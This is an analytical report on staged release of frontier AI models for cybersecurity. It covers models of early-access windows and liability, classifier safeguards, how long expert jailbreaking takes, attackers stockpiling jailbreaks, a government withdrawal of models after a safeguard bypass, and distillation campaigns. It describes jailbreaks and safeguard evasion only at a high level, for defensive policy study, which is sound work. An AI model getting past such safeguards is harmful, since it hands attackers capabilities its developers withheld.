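Project Glasswing was a single early-access stage, so its record cannot show whether a longer or shorter one would have protected more people. Two mathematical models from 2026 address that question. *The Oracle's Gambit*, by Christoph Landolt and three colleagues, calculates how long a developer should let only defenders use a new AI model. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, considers what would make defenders use that time.

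### A race between patch and exploit

Landolt and colleagues describe a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a move and the other players respond. The leader is an AI developer, and the other players are a defender and an attacker. The developer commits to a window of *W* rounds during which the defender has the new AI model and the attacker has only the previous one. Afterwards everyone has the new model. *W* = 0 is an immediate public release. The developer can also choose an embargo, which keeps both sides on the previous model until the game ends.

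The defender and the attacker then compete over one to three flaws for 48 rounds. In each round, each tries one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, after which it can attack in every remaining round. Once the patch has shipped, the attacker can instead reverse-engineer it into an exploit in a single step, even without having found the flaw.

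Shipping always succeeds. Every other step succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's AI model, and a player that fails can try again in the next round.

| Step | Symbol | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw (both sides) | *f* | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Writing an exploit | *x* | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Reverse-engineering a patch | *r* | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Writing a patch | *p* | 0.24 | 0.31 |
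| Testing a patch | *t* | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A step that succeeds with probability *f* takes 1/*f* rounds on average. The attacker therefore needs 1/*f* + 1/*x* rounds to have an exploit, and the defender needs 1/*f* + 1/*p* + 1/*t* + 1 rounds to ship a patch. If both use Mythos Preview, the averages are:

- attacker: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 rounds
- defender: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 rounds

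A round lasts seven days, so the exploit is ready about three weeks before the patch. If the developer keeps the attacker on Opus 4.6, the attacker needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 ≈ 11.7 rounds, and the patch comes out about eleven days before the exploit.

In the game, the share of users who have installed the patch *k* rounds after it ships is *C* = min(1, *ρk*). With *ρ* = 0.11, coverage rises linearly and is complete after about nine rounds, or 63 days. Each round of attacks does *d*(1 − *C*) damage. Landolt and colleagues set *d* to 1, so one unit of damage is one round of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched.

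These averages give a rough idea of what early access is worth for a single flaw. Under public release, the attacker does about 3.1 units of damage before the patch ships and another 4.5 while users install it, for a total of 7.6. An attacker with Opus 4.6 starts when some users are already safe and does only about 3.1. This calculation leaves out reverse-engineering and luck. Luck matters a great deal because writing an exploit with Mythos Preview takes 3.8 rounds on average but has a 5% chance of taking more than ten. The full game includes both reverse-engineering and luck. Landolt and colleagues solve it by working backwards from the last round to find each side's best move in every possible situation.

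### Better AI for both sides

The main result is that defenders benefit from having better AI than the attacker, but barely from an improvement that both sides share. As the shared model advances from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become about a quarter more frequent, and the defender's welfare rises only from −13.79 to −13.22. (Welfare is negative because it counts only damage and the cost of the defender's work.) If the attacker instead stays on Opus 4.6 throughout, welfare rises to −9.47 and attacks are about as frequent as when both sides used GPT-4o.

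Landolt and colleagues compare the shared improvement to a Red Queen's race, in which everyone runs faster and nobody gets ahead. They attribute it to the defender's longer sequence of steps. This seems to be only part of the reason, judging by their own probabilities and the average times for all five AI models.

| Model that both sides use | Rounds to an exploit | Rounds to a shipped patch | Ready first on average |
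|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 | Defender, by 4.6 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 | Defender, by 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 | Attacker, by 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 | Attacker, by 1.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 | Attacker, by 3.1 |

The defender has more steps in every row but is faster in the first two. The attacker then overtakes the defender because AI improved more at the attacker's work. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the probability of writing an exploit rose 6.5-fold, compared with 3.4-fold for writing a patch and 3.1-fold for testing one. A future model that improved mainly at writing and testing patches could help defenders even if everyone got it on the same day.

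### The best window

The developer in the game wants to protect the defender, but making the public wait lowers its payoff. That payoff is *U* = *u* − *cW*, where *u* is the defender's welfare, *W* is the number of rounds of delay, and *c* is the penalty per round. Landolt and colleagues set *c* to 0.05 and also penalize the defender 0.05 for each step it tries. An embargo counts as a delay of all 48 rounds.

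With two flaws, the best window after Opus 4.6 is 24 rounds, or about 168 days. It improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 compared with public release. The published results imply these payoffs:

| Policy | Defender's welfare | Cost of delay | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | −13.22 | 0 | −13.22 |
| Window of 24 rounds | −9.74 | 1.20 | −10.94 |
| Attacker on Opus 4.6 for all 48 rounds | −9.47 | 2.40 | −11.87 |

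The first 24 rounds of the 48-round window bring over 90% of the possible benefit. The other 24 add only 0.27 to welfare and carry a delay penalty of 1.20. An embargo has almost no chance of being the best option in this game, since it imposes as much delay as the full window and leaves the defender with a weaker model.

Landolt and colleagues also tested whether the result depends on the exact probabilities. For each of the four upgrades from one model to the next, they drew 150 sets of probabilities from the estimated ranges and solved the one-flaw version of the game. Early access was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the draws. The share was highest for the upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, where early access reduced attacks by 23% on average and the median window was 12 rounds.

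Adding a second flaw doubles the best window from 12 rounds to 24. Glasswing members had thousands of flaws to deal with, but the game becomes impossible to solve with far fewer, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of flaws. A developer therefore could not put the 168-day figure in a release schedule.

### Why testing matters more than reverse-engineering

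Landolt and colleagues varied each of the five probabilities to see which ones matter. Testing and writing patches had the largest effects on the success of attacks and on the defender's welfare, and reverse-engineering had the smallest.

The defender has to complete every step, so a slow test delays shipping the patch and everything after it. If the defender has two flaws to fix, time spent testing one patch also delays work on the other. The attacker needs only one exploit to start doing damage, and if it has trouble writing one, it can wait for the patch and reverse-engineer that. When both sides use the same AI model, finding flaws faster both helps and hurts the defender, because the attacker finds them faster too. This fits the backlog in Project Glasswing, where the model found flaws much faster than maintainers could patch them.

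Reverse-engineering matters less because it becomes possible only when users have started to install the patch, and because an attacker that has already found the flaw can write an exploit independently nearly as quickly. With Mythos Preview, reverse-engineering takes 3.4 rounds on average and writing an exploit independently takes 3.8, so making reverse-engineering a little faster changes little. Attackers in the game still use reverse-engineering heavily when users install the patch slowly, and its share reaches 54% with two flaws. They stop using it when all users install within about two weeks.

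### When the attacker gets the model early

The game assumes that the window lasts until the developer ends it. Landolt and colleagues do not model a leak, but adding one is straightforward. The calculations in this part extend their game and are not among their results.

Let *L* be the round in which the attacker gains the new capability through a leak, a theft or another developer's release. The attacker then stays on the previous model only until round *L* or round *W*, whichever comes first. The defender's welfare depends on that earlier round, but the loss from delay still depends on *W* if the developer doesn't release the model to the public sooner.

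If the attacker gains the capability immediately, *L* is 0 and both sides have the new model from the start, so the defender's welfare is −13.22, the same as under public release. A developer that still made the public wait 24 rounds would lose 1.20 and gain nothing, so its best window is zero.

Even a poor copy could remove most of the defender's lead. If the attacker's probabilities move only 22% of the way from those of Opus 4.6 to those of Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 10.2 rounds to produce an exploit, the same number the defender needs to ship a patch.

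A developer usually has to plan without knowing *L*. Suppose the attacker has the same chance *q* of gaining the full capability in each round. Suppose also that each of the first 24 rounds of head start is worth 3.48/24 = 0.145 to the defender and later rounds are worth almost nothing. The *w*th round of the window helps only if no leak has happened by then, which has probability (1 − *q*)^*w*. A developer that would not notice a leak should therefore include that round only if (1 − *q*)^*w* × 0.145 is greater than 0.05.

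A developer that notices a leak immediately and then opens the model to everyone should still plan for 24 rounds. Leaks make the plan less valuable but don't make a shorter one better, because as long as no leak has happened, waiting one more round has the same ratio of expected benefit to expected downside as it would without the risk.

| Chance of a leak per round | Best plan if the developer never notices | Average head start | Best plan if it notices at once | Average head start |
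|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 rounds | 24 rounds | 24 rounds | 24 rounds |
| 1% | 24 rounds | 21.2 rounds | 24 rounds | 21.2 rounds |
| 5% | 20 rounds | 12.2 rounds | 24 rounds | 13.5 rounds |
| 10% | 10 rounds | 5.9 rounds | 24 rounds | 8.3 rounds |
| 20% | 4 rounds | 2.4 rounds | 24 rounds | 4.0 rounds |

If fifty organisations each had a 0.1% chance of a leak per week, their combined weekly chance would be about 5%, as in the third row. At that rate, early access still provides about half of the planned head start.

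Another developer's release may end the window sooner than a leak would. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If OpenAI's safeguards had been useless, the two rounds in that gap would have been worth about 0.3 to the defender, a twelfth of the value of the full window. Members who had used the model for several weeks before the announcement gained correspondingly more.

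Some commentators conclude that restricting access is hardly worth the trouble, most bluntly Uren (2026) in the title of a June newsletter, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites unauthorised use of Mythos and a leak of Claude source code, and suggests that the capability's spread may be inevitable. But even an inevitable spread leaves an adaptation buffer unless it happens almost at once. Unauthorised use also speeds up only the criminals who are among the users, and a game with one attacker cannot distinguish them from other criminals.

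### When the attacker can hurry

The defender in *The Oracle's Gambit* never cuts back on effort, because the cost of its work does not affect how it plays against the attacker. But a real company, like the vendor in Arora and colleagues' disclosure model, may do too little if others bear most of the damage. Gans therefore adds liability, the share of the harm that the defender must pay for.

In Gans's model, a bank and an attacker both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. Early access lets the bank start searching first, but how hard it searches depends on its liability, so a bank that pays for little of the harm will make little use of even a long head start.

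Making the bank pay for everything may not be best, because an attacker that expects rapid repairs has a reason to hurry and exploit flaws before they are fixed. The bank then spends more on defence and prevents fewer break-ins than it would if the attacker kept its old pace.

In an example with invented numbers, the bank's software has one flaw, and a break-in gains the attacker 100 and causes harm of 100. The attacker can search quickly, which takes 10 days and costs 20, or slowly, which takes 30 days and costs 5. Searching hard costs the bank an extra 20 per 30 days. The attacker cannot watch the bank but knows how much liability it has.

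| | Attacker searches quickly | Attacker searches slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Bank searches a little | 97% chance of a break-in, attacker gains 77 | 91% chance, attacker gains 86 |
| Bank searches hard | 74% chance of a break-in, attacker gains 54 | 41% chance, attacker gains 36 |

If the bank pays for all the harm, searching hard saves it at least 23 and costs 20, so it searches hard. The attacker expects this and searches quickly. Harm and extra defence together cost 74 + 20 = 94. If the bank pays for only 30% of the harm, searching hard would save it at most 15, so it doesn't search hard, the attacker searches slowly, and the total is 91. Full liability reduces the expected harm by 17 but adds 20 in defence costs, so the total is slightly lower under partial liability.

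If the bank has a 30-day head start and full liability, it searches hard for 60 days at a cost of 40, and the chance that the flaw survives a slow attack falls to about 17%. This leaves too little to steal to justify paying for a quick search, so the attacker searches slowly. The total is about 57. With 30% liability, the bank still does not search hard, and the total is about 84. This agrees with Gans's finding that a longer preparation period calls for equal or higher liability, because the bank can respond to the stronger incentive while the attacker is still excluded. In Gans's main case, full liability is best once the window is long enough.

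The developer's choice then depends on how much the public would benefit from the AI model. In the same example, suppose that a 30-day delay loses a tenth of that benefit and that nobody breaks in if the developer withholds the model from both sides.

| Benefit of public access | Withholding | 30 days of early access, full liability | Immediate release, partial liability | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
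| 50 | 0 | −12 | −41 | Withholding |
| 200 | 0 | 123 | 109 | Early access |
| 600 | 0 | 483 | 509 | Immediate release |

Gans finds the same three outcomes when a planner chooses liability and timing together. A greater benefit from public access can justify both a shorter window and weaker liability. Gans's model treats withholding more evenly than *The Oracle's Gambit*, where an embargo can hardly ever be the best option.

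The two models also represent progress in AI differently. Landolt and colleagues find that a larger jump between two generations of AI calls for a longer window, because the defender has a bigger advantage. Gans considers an improvement in searching that helps both sides equally. This improvement makes early access the best choice in more circumstances, but the window does not have to be longer, presumably because the bank also clears its software faster.

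Liability has a different effect when AI providers pay the compensation. It weakens the target's own defence and raises attackers' profits, according to a later paper by Gans described in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026). A government that wants hospitals or banks to use early access would therefore have to be careful about whom it holds liable. Gans's policy results for early access apply only when the bank's initial exposure is small enough, so they may not hold for an organisation with thousands of unfixed flaws.

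### The assumptions behind the 168 days

Landolt and colleagues got the probabilities in *The Oracle's Gambit* by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and estimate them from benchmark results and developers' reports. Because one AI model played all five roles, the estimates are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The 80% to 95% figures reflect only the spread between those estimates, not the probability that early access is the right policy. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) takes a more direct approach by comparing how well AI agents exploit and repair the same vulnerable software. Results of this kind would be a better basis for the probabilities in *The Oracle's Gambit*.

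The seven-day round matters just as much. Mythos Preview built exploits in hours in Anthropic's test on published patches, so one attempt per week is very slow. In the simple one-flaw calculation, if both sides could try a step every day while users still took 63 days to install the patch, the damage under public release would equal about 35 days of attacks on an unpatched flaw. Keeping the attacker on Opus 4.6 would reduce that to 30 days, a saving of 13%, compared with 59% when a round lasts a week. Early access would then achieve little unless users also installed patches faster.

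That calculation may be too pessimistic, because in the game any AI model can find any flaw if it tries often enough. In practice, an older model may never find some flaws, however many attempts it gets. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6. If attackers could never find most of those flaws with the older model, keeping the new one from them would be worth much more than it is in the game.

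Landolt and colleagues take their 63-day figure from an industry average for fixing a flaw, but their game uses it as the time by which every user has installed the patch. Because coverage rises in a straight line, the average user would be safe after 32 days. To match the industry average, installation by all users would have to take 126 days. With that change, early access prevents about as much damage in the one-flaw calculation as before, but this is 38% of the total damage instead of 59%.

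There is even less evidence for the assumed cost of delay. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and chose one at which a medium-length window comes out best, so that result is partly due to their choice. They acknowledge this and show how the window shrinks as the cost rises. The 24-round window beats public release only if a week's delay costs less than 0.145, about 15% of the damage from a week of attacks on one unpatched flaw. They also assume that the developer cares about the defender's losses as much as its own. If it gave them a tenth of that weight, the 24-round window would be worth 0.35 to the developer, less than its cost of 1.20.

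The defender in the game can see exactly how far the attacker has got with each flaw and can work on the most urgent one first. Real defenders rarely have this information. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the defender too strong, but argue that early access helps because of the gap in capability, not because of this information. It is plausible that early access would still help without it, but the best length of early access could change considerably, since a defender that cannot tell which flaws are urgent needs more time to protect itself.

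The game ends after a single release, with no other developers and no new flaws. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), by contrast, distinguishes a fixed set of weaknesses from a growing one and requires earlier repairs to survive later updates. A company that ships new code every week never finishes repairing weaknesses, so it may need continuing access to a model at least as good as the attackers'.

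Evidence from Project Glasswing fits the main prediction only loosely. Mosk found that companies with access fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, and that the share of their flaws exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds compared with Chinese companies. But the number of exploited flaws did not change. The companies had more than doubled their disclosures, which alone would cut the share by more than half. Mosk also could not observe when users installed the patches, which matters more as AI gets faster.

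In the game, attackers get the new model's full ability on the day of public release. But a developer can put safeguards on the public version, and if they work, attackers' abilities stay closer to what the previous generation allowed, even after the early-access window ends.

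## Public release behind safeguards in 2026

Anthropic released the same model in two versions, the public Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. This gave everyone access to most of the model's abilities but still limited the dangerous ones to certain users. The restricted stage of such a release has no planned end date and lasts until somebody gets past the public model's safeguards.

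### What stops a dangerous request

Fable relies heavily on *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation. They look for content about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. When a classifier flags something, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. An attacker whom the classifiers stop can only use an older model, much like the attacker during the window in *The Oracle's Gambit*.

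Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, with a much wider safety margin than for any earlier model. Programmers get some needless refusals as a result, but a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers reaches requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to do much harm. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a *universal* jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

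OpenAI uses similar layers for GPT-5.6, which it released in three sizes named Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that classifiers check the answer while the model is still writing it. If they detect a possible violation, the system can pause while a larger model reviews the conversation, and it withholds the answer if the review finds one. OpenAI may also review the account's other conversations. This helps because a program's maintainer and an attacker can both ask the model to look for flaws in it, and the difference may show only over many requests.

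### How long the safeguards hold

Experts at the UK's AISI try to break these safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time they needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. UK AISI reports a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request, which is probably the same comparison. The institute still broke every system it tested.

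| Model | Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, reported in 2025 | AISI | Broken after 10 minutes and after 7 hours |
| OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in May 2026 | AISI | Gave hacking tips after about 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, before launch | AISI | Universal jailbreaks in every round, some within hours |
| Claude Fable 5, before launch | Anthropic's testers and a bug bounty | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours |

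The May result comes from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story. The GPT-5.6 result comes from OpenAI's own safety report, as summarised by the security vendor Penligent. The jailbreaks worked on long hacking tasks and did not seem to make the model less skilled. OpenAI had used over 700,000 hours of computing to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, but AISI's findings suggest that the search missed some.

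Fable's 1,000 hours are not directly comparable with AISI's six, because a hundred people who each try for ten hours may learn less than one experienced team does in a day. AISI had also made some progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable, though Anthropic reported at the end of June that nobody had found one. But in February, UK AISI had announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a long period without one does not guarantee that none will be found.

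Better safeguards come from deliberate work rather than more capable models. Davies found that a model's capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. Protection also varies by subject. Experts needed 5 hours to get help with biological misuse, but 10 minutes to get other harmful content. Developers seem to have sensibly focused on the areas where they expect the worst harm, but safeguards that work against biological misuse may do little to prevent hacking.

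Seven hours of expert work also gives defenders little time by itself, because a skilled attacker can finish in a day and maintainers need weeks to patch a flaw. The difficulty mainly keeps out people without the skill, and it gives the developer more failed attempts to notice.

### Why a jailbreak is easier to undo than a copy

The developer of a closed model still controls it after a jailbreak, and can block the technique, ban the account or, if neither is enough, withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this, and Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

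The effectiveness of this control depends on how quickly the developer blocks jailbreaks. Suppose an attacker takes *b* days to develop a jailbreak, which works for *w* days until the developer blocks it, and the attacker then immediately starts on another. The attacker has a working jailbreak for *w*/(*b* + *w*) of the time. If a jailbreak takes one day to develop and two weeks to block, the attacker has access 93% of the time. Blocking it in one day reduces this to 50%. If each jailbreak also takes ten days to develop, the share falls to 9%.

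Both companies have tried to respond to jailbreaks faster. OpenAI reproduces reported jailbreaks, blocks them and tests the model again. Anthropic set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale covers how much more a jailbreak lets users do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still requires and how easily others could obtain the technique. This should keep companies from treating every embarrassing answer as an emergency, but they can only apply the scale to jailbreaks they know about.

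### Attackers who wait

An attacker who has found a good jailbreak may wait to use it. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 safety measures, including staged release. Some objected that people planning misuse could wait for the full release. The survey's list of eight priority measures included filtering of inputs and outputs but not staged release.

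*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from 2026, turns the objection into a small model. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover, so an attacker may get more from saving it for a stronger AI model. Let *h* be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months after which it has a 50% chance of still working. Let *τ* be the number of months in which AI capability doubles. The essay assumes that each doubling adds the same amount to what the attacker can gain, so a jailbreak worth $100 today would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting *t* months, compared with using the jailbreak now, is

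*U* = 2^(−*t*/*h*) × (1 + *t*/*τ*).

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is the growth in its value. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best wait, *t* = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*, or no wait if that is negative. For *τ*, the essay uses 4.3 months, the evaluation group METR's estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can complete.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance that it still works then | Expected value compared with immediate use |
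|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

Waiting is worthwhile only if jailbreaks that attackers keep secret have a half-life longer than about three months, and nobody has published a reliable figure for this. The essay mentions an estimate of about five years for the median lifetime of a software zero-day, but a jailbreak probably stops working sooner because each new model tends to come with retrained safeguards. However, some new models remain vulnerable to very common jailbreaks.

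Some evidence supports the assumption that capability makes waiting more attractive. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke in with their cyber safeguards off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Someone who had saved a jailbreak since the summer could therefore do much more with it in December, if it still worked. The essay adds that skilled criminals who have never bothered with jailbreaks may start once the models are useful to them.

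### What a quiet early stage can prove

A developer can learn very little from a few weeks without misuse about attackers who are willing to wait for the full release. A jailbreak with a half-life of six months has about a 95% chance of surviving a two-week preview, so its owner risks little by waiting. And if the preview is open only to selected companies, most criminals could not have misused the model during it even if they had wanted to act immediately.

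Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its safeguards have a serious hole. If attackers would have an 80% chance of revealing such a hole during the preview, and none is revealed, the developer's estimate should fall to 17%. If they would have only a 10% chance of revealing it, because most of them wait or have no access, the estimate should fall only to 47%.

Paid testers are more informative because they have no reason to hold back what they find. If AISI's experts cannot break a safeguard in a month, that is some evidence of its strength, but it doesn't show whether the safeguard would stop attackers with more time or better methods. A preview can also show whether ordinary users can work without constant interruptions, which OpenAI gave as one purpose of its GPT-5.6 preview.

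However, staging also gives defenders time to patch their software, and the objection does not apply to that purpose. If an attacker waits for the full release, defenders have the whole early stage to make repairs. The attacker's jailbreak may still work by then, but the flaws it was going to help exploit may be gone. In the essay's model, suppose the jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months and defenders also remove half of the attacker's opportunities every 12 months. The expected gain then shrinks as if the half-life were only 6 months, so the best wait falls from 13 months to about 4. This assumes that defenders use the time. Stronger AI models can also find new flaws, so a single round of repairs will not discourage patient attackers for long.

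### The withdrawal of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after Fable and Mythos were released, the US Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

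According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

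If that is right, the withdrawal kept no new capability from attackers using this jailbreak. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but comparing models on the same task is the right test. On 12 June the government could not rule out that the technique would unlock more, so a short interruption to find out was defensible. It is harder to see why vetted defenders should have lost access to Mythos, which had fewer safeguards by design, because of a weakness in the public version's safeguards.

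Anthropic used the time to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that they considered both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referring to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they reach people who should not have them.

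The 19 days produced a better safeguard against one minor jailbreak, more government testing and the draft severity scale. They also left US defenders without the stronger model for two weeks, and international Glasswing partners without it for longer, while thousands of known flaws still had no patch.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Later in June, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model before its launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American AI company. According to Quartz (2026), the request came from the White House's cyber and science policy offices, which wanted to test the security of new models before a wider release.

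OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI said the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some components of an exploit but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI still considered a phased release prudent, because such tests cannot cover every way of using a model.

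OpenAI objected to making this kind of government access process permanent because it keeps the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else. The objection is strongest for Terra, the mid-sized version. OpenAI described its performance as competitive with GPT-5.5's, and the public already had GPT-5.5, so holding Terra back can't have bought much time against attackers.

Notebookcheck reports that the early stage has since ended with general availability. OpenAI had planned to use it for further expert testing and to reduce unnecessary refusals. The jailbreaks AISI found before launch show that more testing was worthwhile, and OpenAI blocked the specific ones AISI reported. AISI expected further work to uncover similar ones, so the extra weeks could reduce the number of working jailbreaks but not eliminate them. It is harder to tell what the government did with its time. Approving companies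 one by one controls who can use a model but does not make the model safer.

### Thirty days for the government

The government made its request to OpenAI while it was still working out a general procedure. In an executive order of 2 June, President Trump had directed federal agencies to create a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days. Fortune (2026) describes this as access before the broader release. Statement's *Tech Giant Anthropic Echoes Musk With Call for Global AI Pause* says the 30 days would come before the release to trusted partners, and that the government would have a say in who those partners are. Under the second version, the government would test models before defenders got early access, rather than at the same time.

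The stated aims are secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure. Thirty days should be enough for the first aim, at least for testing safeguards. If experts need hours or days to find a jailbreak, they and the developer can go through several rounds of finding and blocking. Thirty days is not enough to protect a power company that takes two months to install a patch, and the company gains nothing from that time unless it or its software suppliers can use the model or the model's findings.

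After the June withdrawal, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, as well as staff to help with the tests. OpenAI calls its cooperation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position in June. But companies now know that the government can use export controls when it is unhappy with a release, which makes refusing a voluntary request less attractive.

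### The pause announced on 30 November

In an essay published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two separate delays, which some news reports treated as one. Anthropic postponed *pretraining*, the first and longest part of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as people intend. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident prompted this delay.

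The other delay is a pause of no fixed length on the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic's classifiers for detecting misuse "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had already begun when Amodei announced it, and had delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

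In June, Anthropic had dealt with a similar problem by releasing Fable with a very broad biology classifier and refining it afterwards. It said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. By November it was willing to accept a delay. A classifier that blocks too much mostly annoys legitimate users, and a developer can fix that after release. If the classifier lets too much through, the developer has to improve it before releasing the model, because an attack tool can't be taken back once someone has it.

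It is too early to judge whether Anthropic is using the November pause well. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months and was moving more than 100 others. That is a serious commitment, although not all of these staff will work on misuse classifiers. Anthropic had already doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before Fable's launch, and it still found its safeguards inadequate for the models that followed.

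The pause also applies only to Anthropic. Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so another company may publicly release a similar model while Anthropic is still improving its classifiers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, hopes that competitors will copy such restraint, as they have copied other practices that helped Anthropic to recruit. If they do not, attackers will use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, and the pause will have bought defenders time only if Anthropic's model would have been the weakest in that respect.

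## Distillation campaigns against Claude and GPT models

A rival can copy much of a public model's skill without asking it anything dangerous, by requesting code, proofs and data analysis and training its own model on the replies. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI described several such campaigns. In one, MiniMax turned to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

### From collected answers to a trained model

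A distiller collects the outputs of one model, the *teacher*, and trains another model, the *student*, on them. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, describes several kinds of output that distillers want.

| What the distiller collects | How the student learns from it |
|---|---|
| Answers, such as finished code | It learns to write similar text when it gets a similar request |
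| Reasoning, the steps a model writes before it answers | It learns to work through problems in the same way |
| Grades and critiques | It tries its own answers and learns to prefer those the teacher rates highly |
| New tasks | It practises on them |

Reasoning is especially valuable for distillation because a correct answer alone doesn't teach the student model how to reach it. Developers therefore usually hide the full reasoning and show users a summary.

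After collecting the outputs, the distiller has to remove wrong and repetitive ones and fine-tune the student on the rest. The distiller will probably then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the student tries many answers to a problem and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics and found that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning worked better than either method alone. The teacher's examples increase the number of problems the student can solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then helps it solve them on the first attempt.

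Reinforcement learning needs a lot of computing power, so a company with few advanced chips could still take months to finish training after collecting all the outputs it wants. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that outputs from some teacher models have unexpectedly made the student worse, so a distiller may have to experiment with the data and collect more. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, says it is unclear and disputed how much capability distillation transfers.

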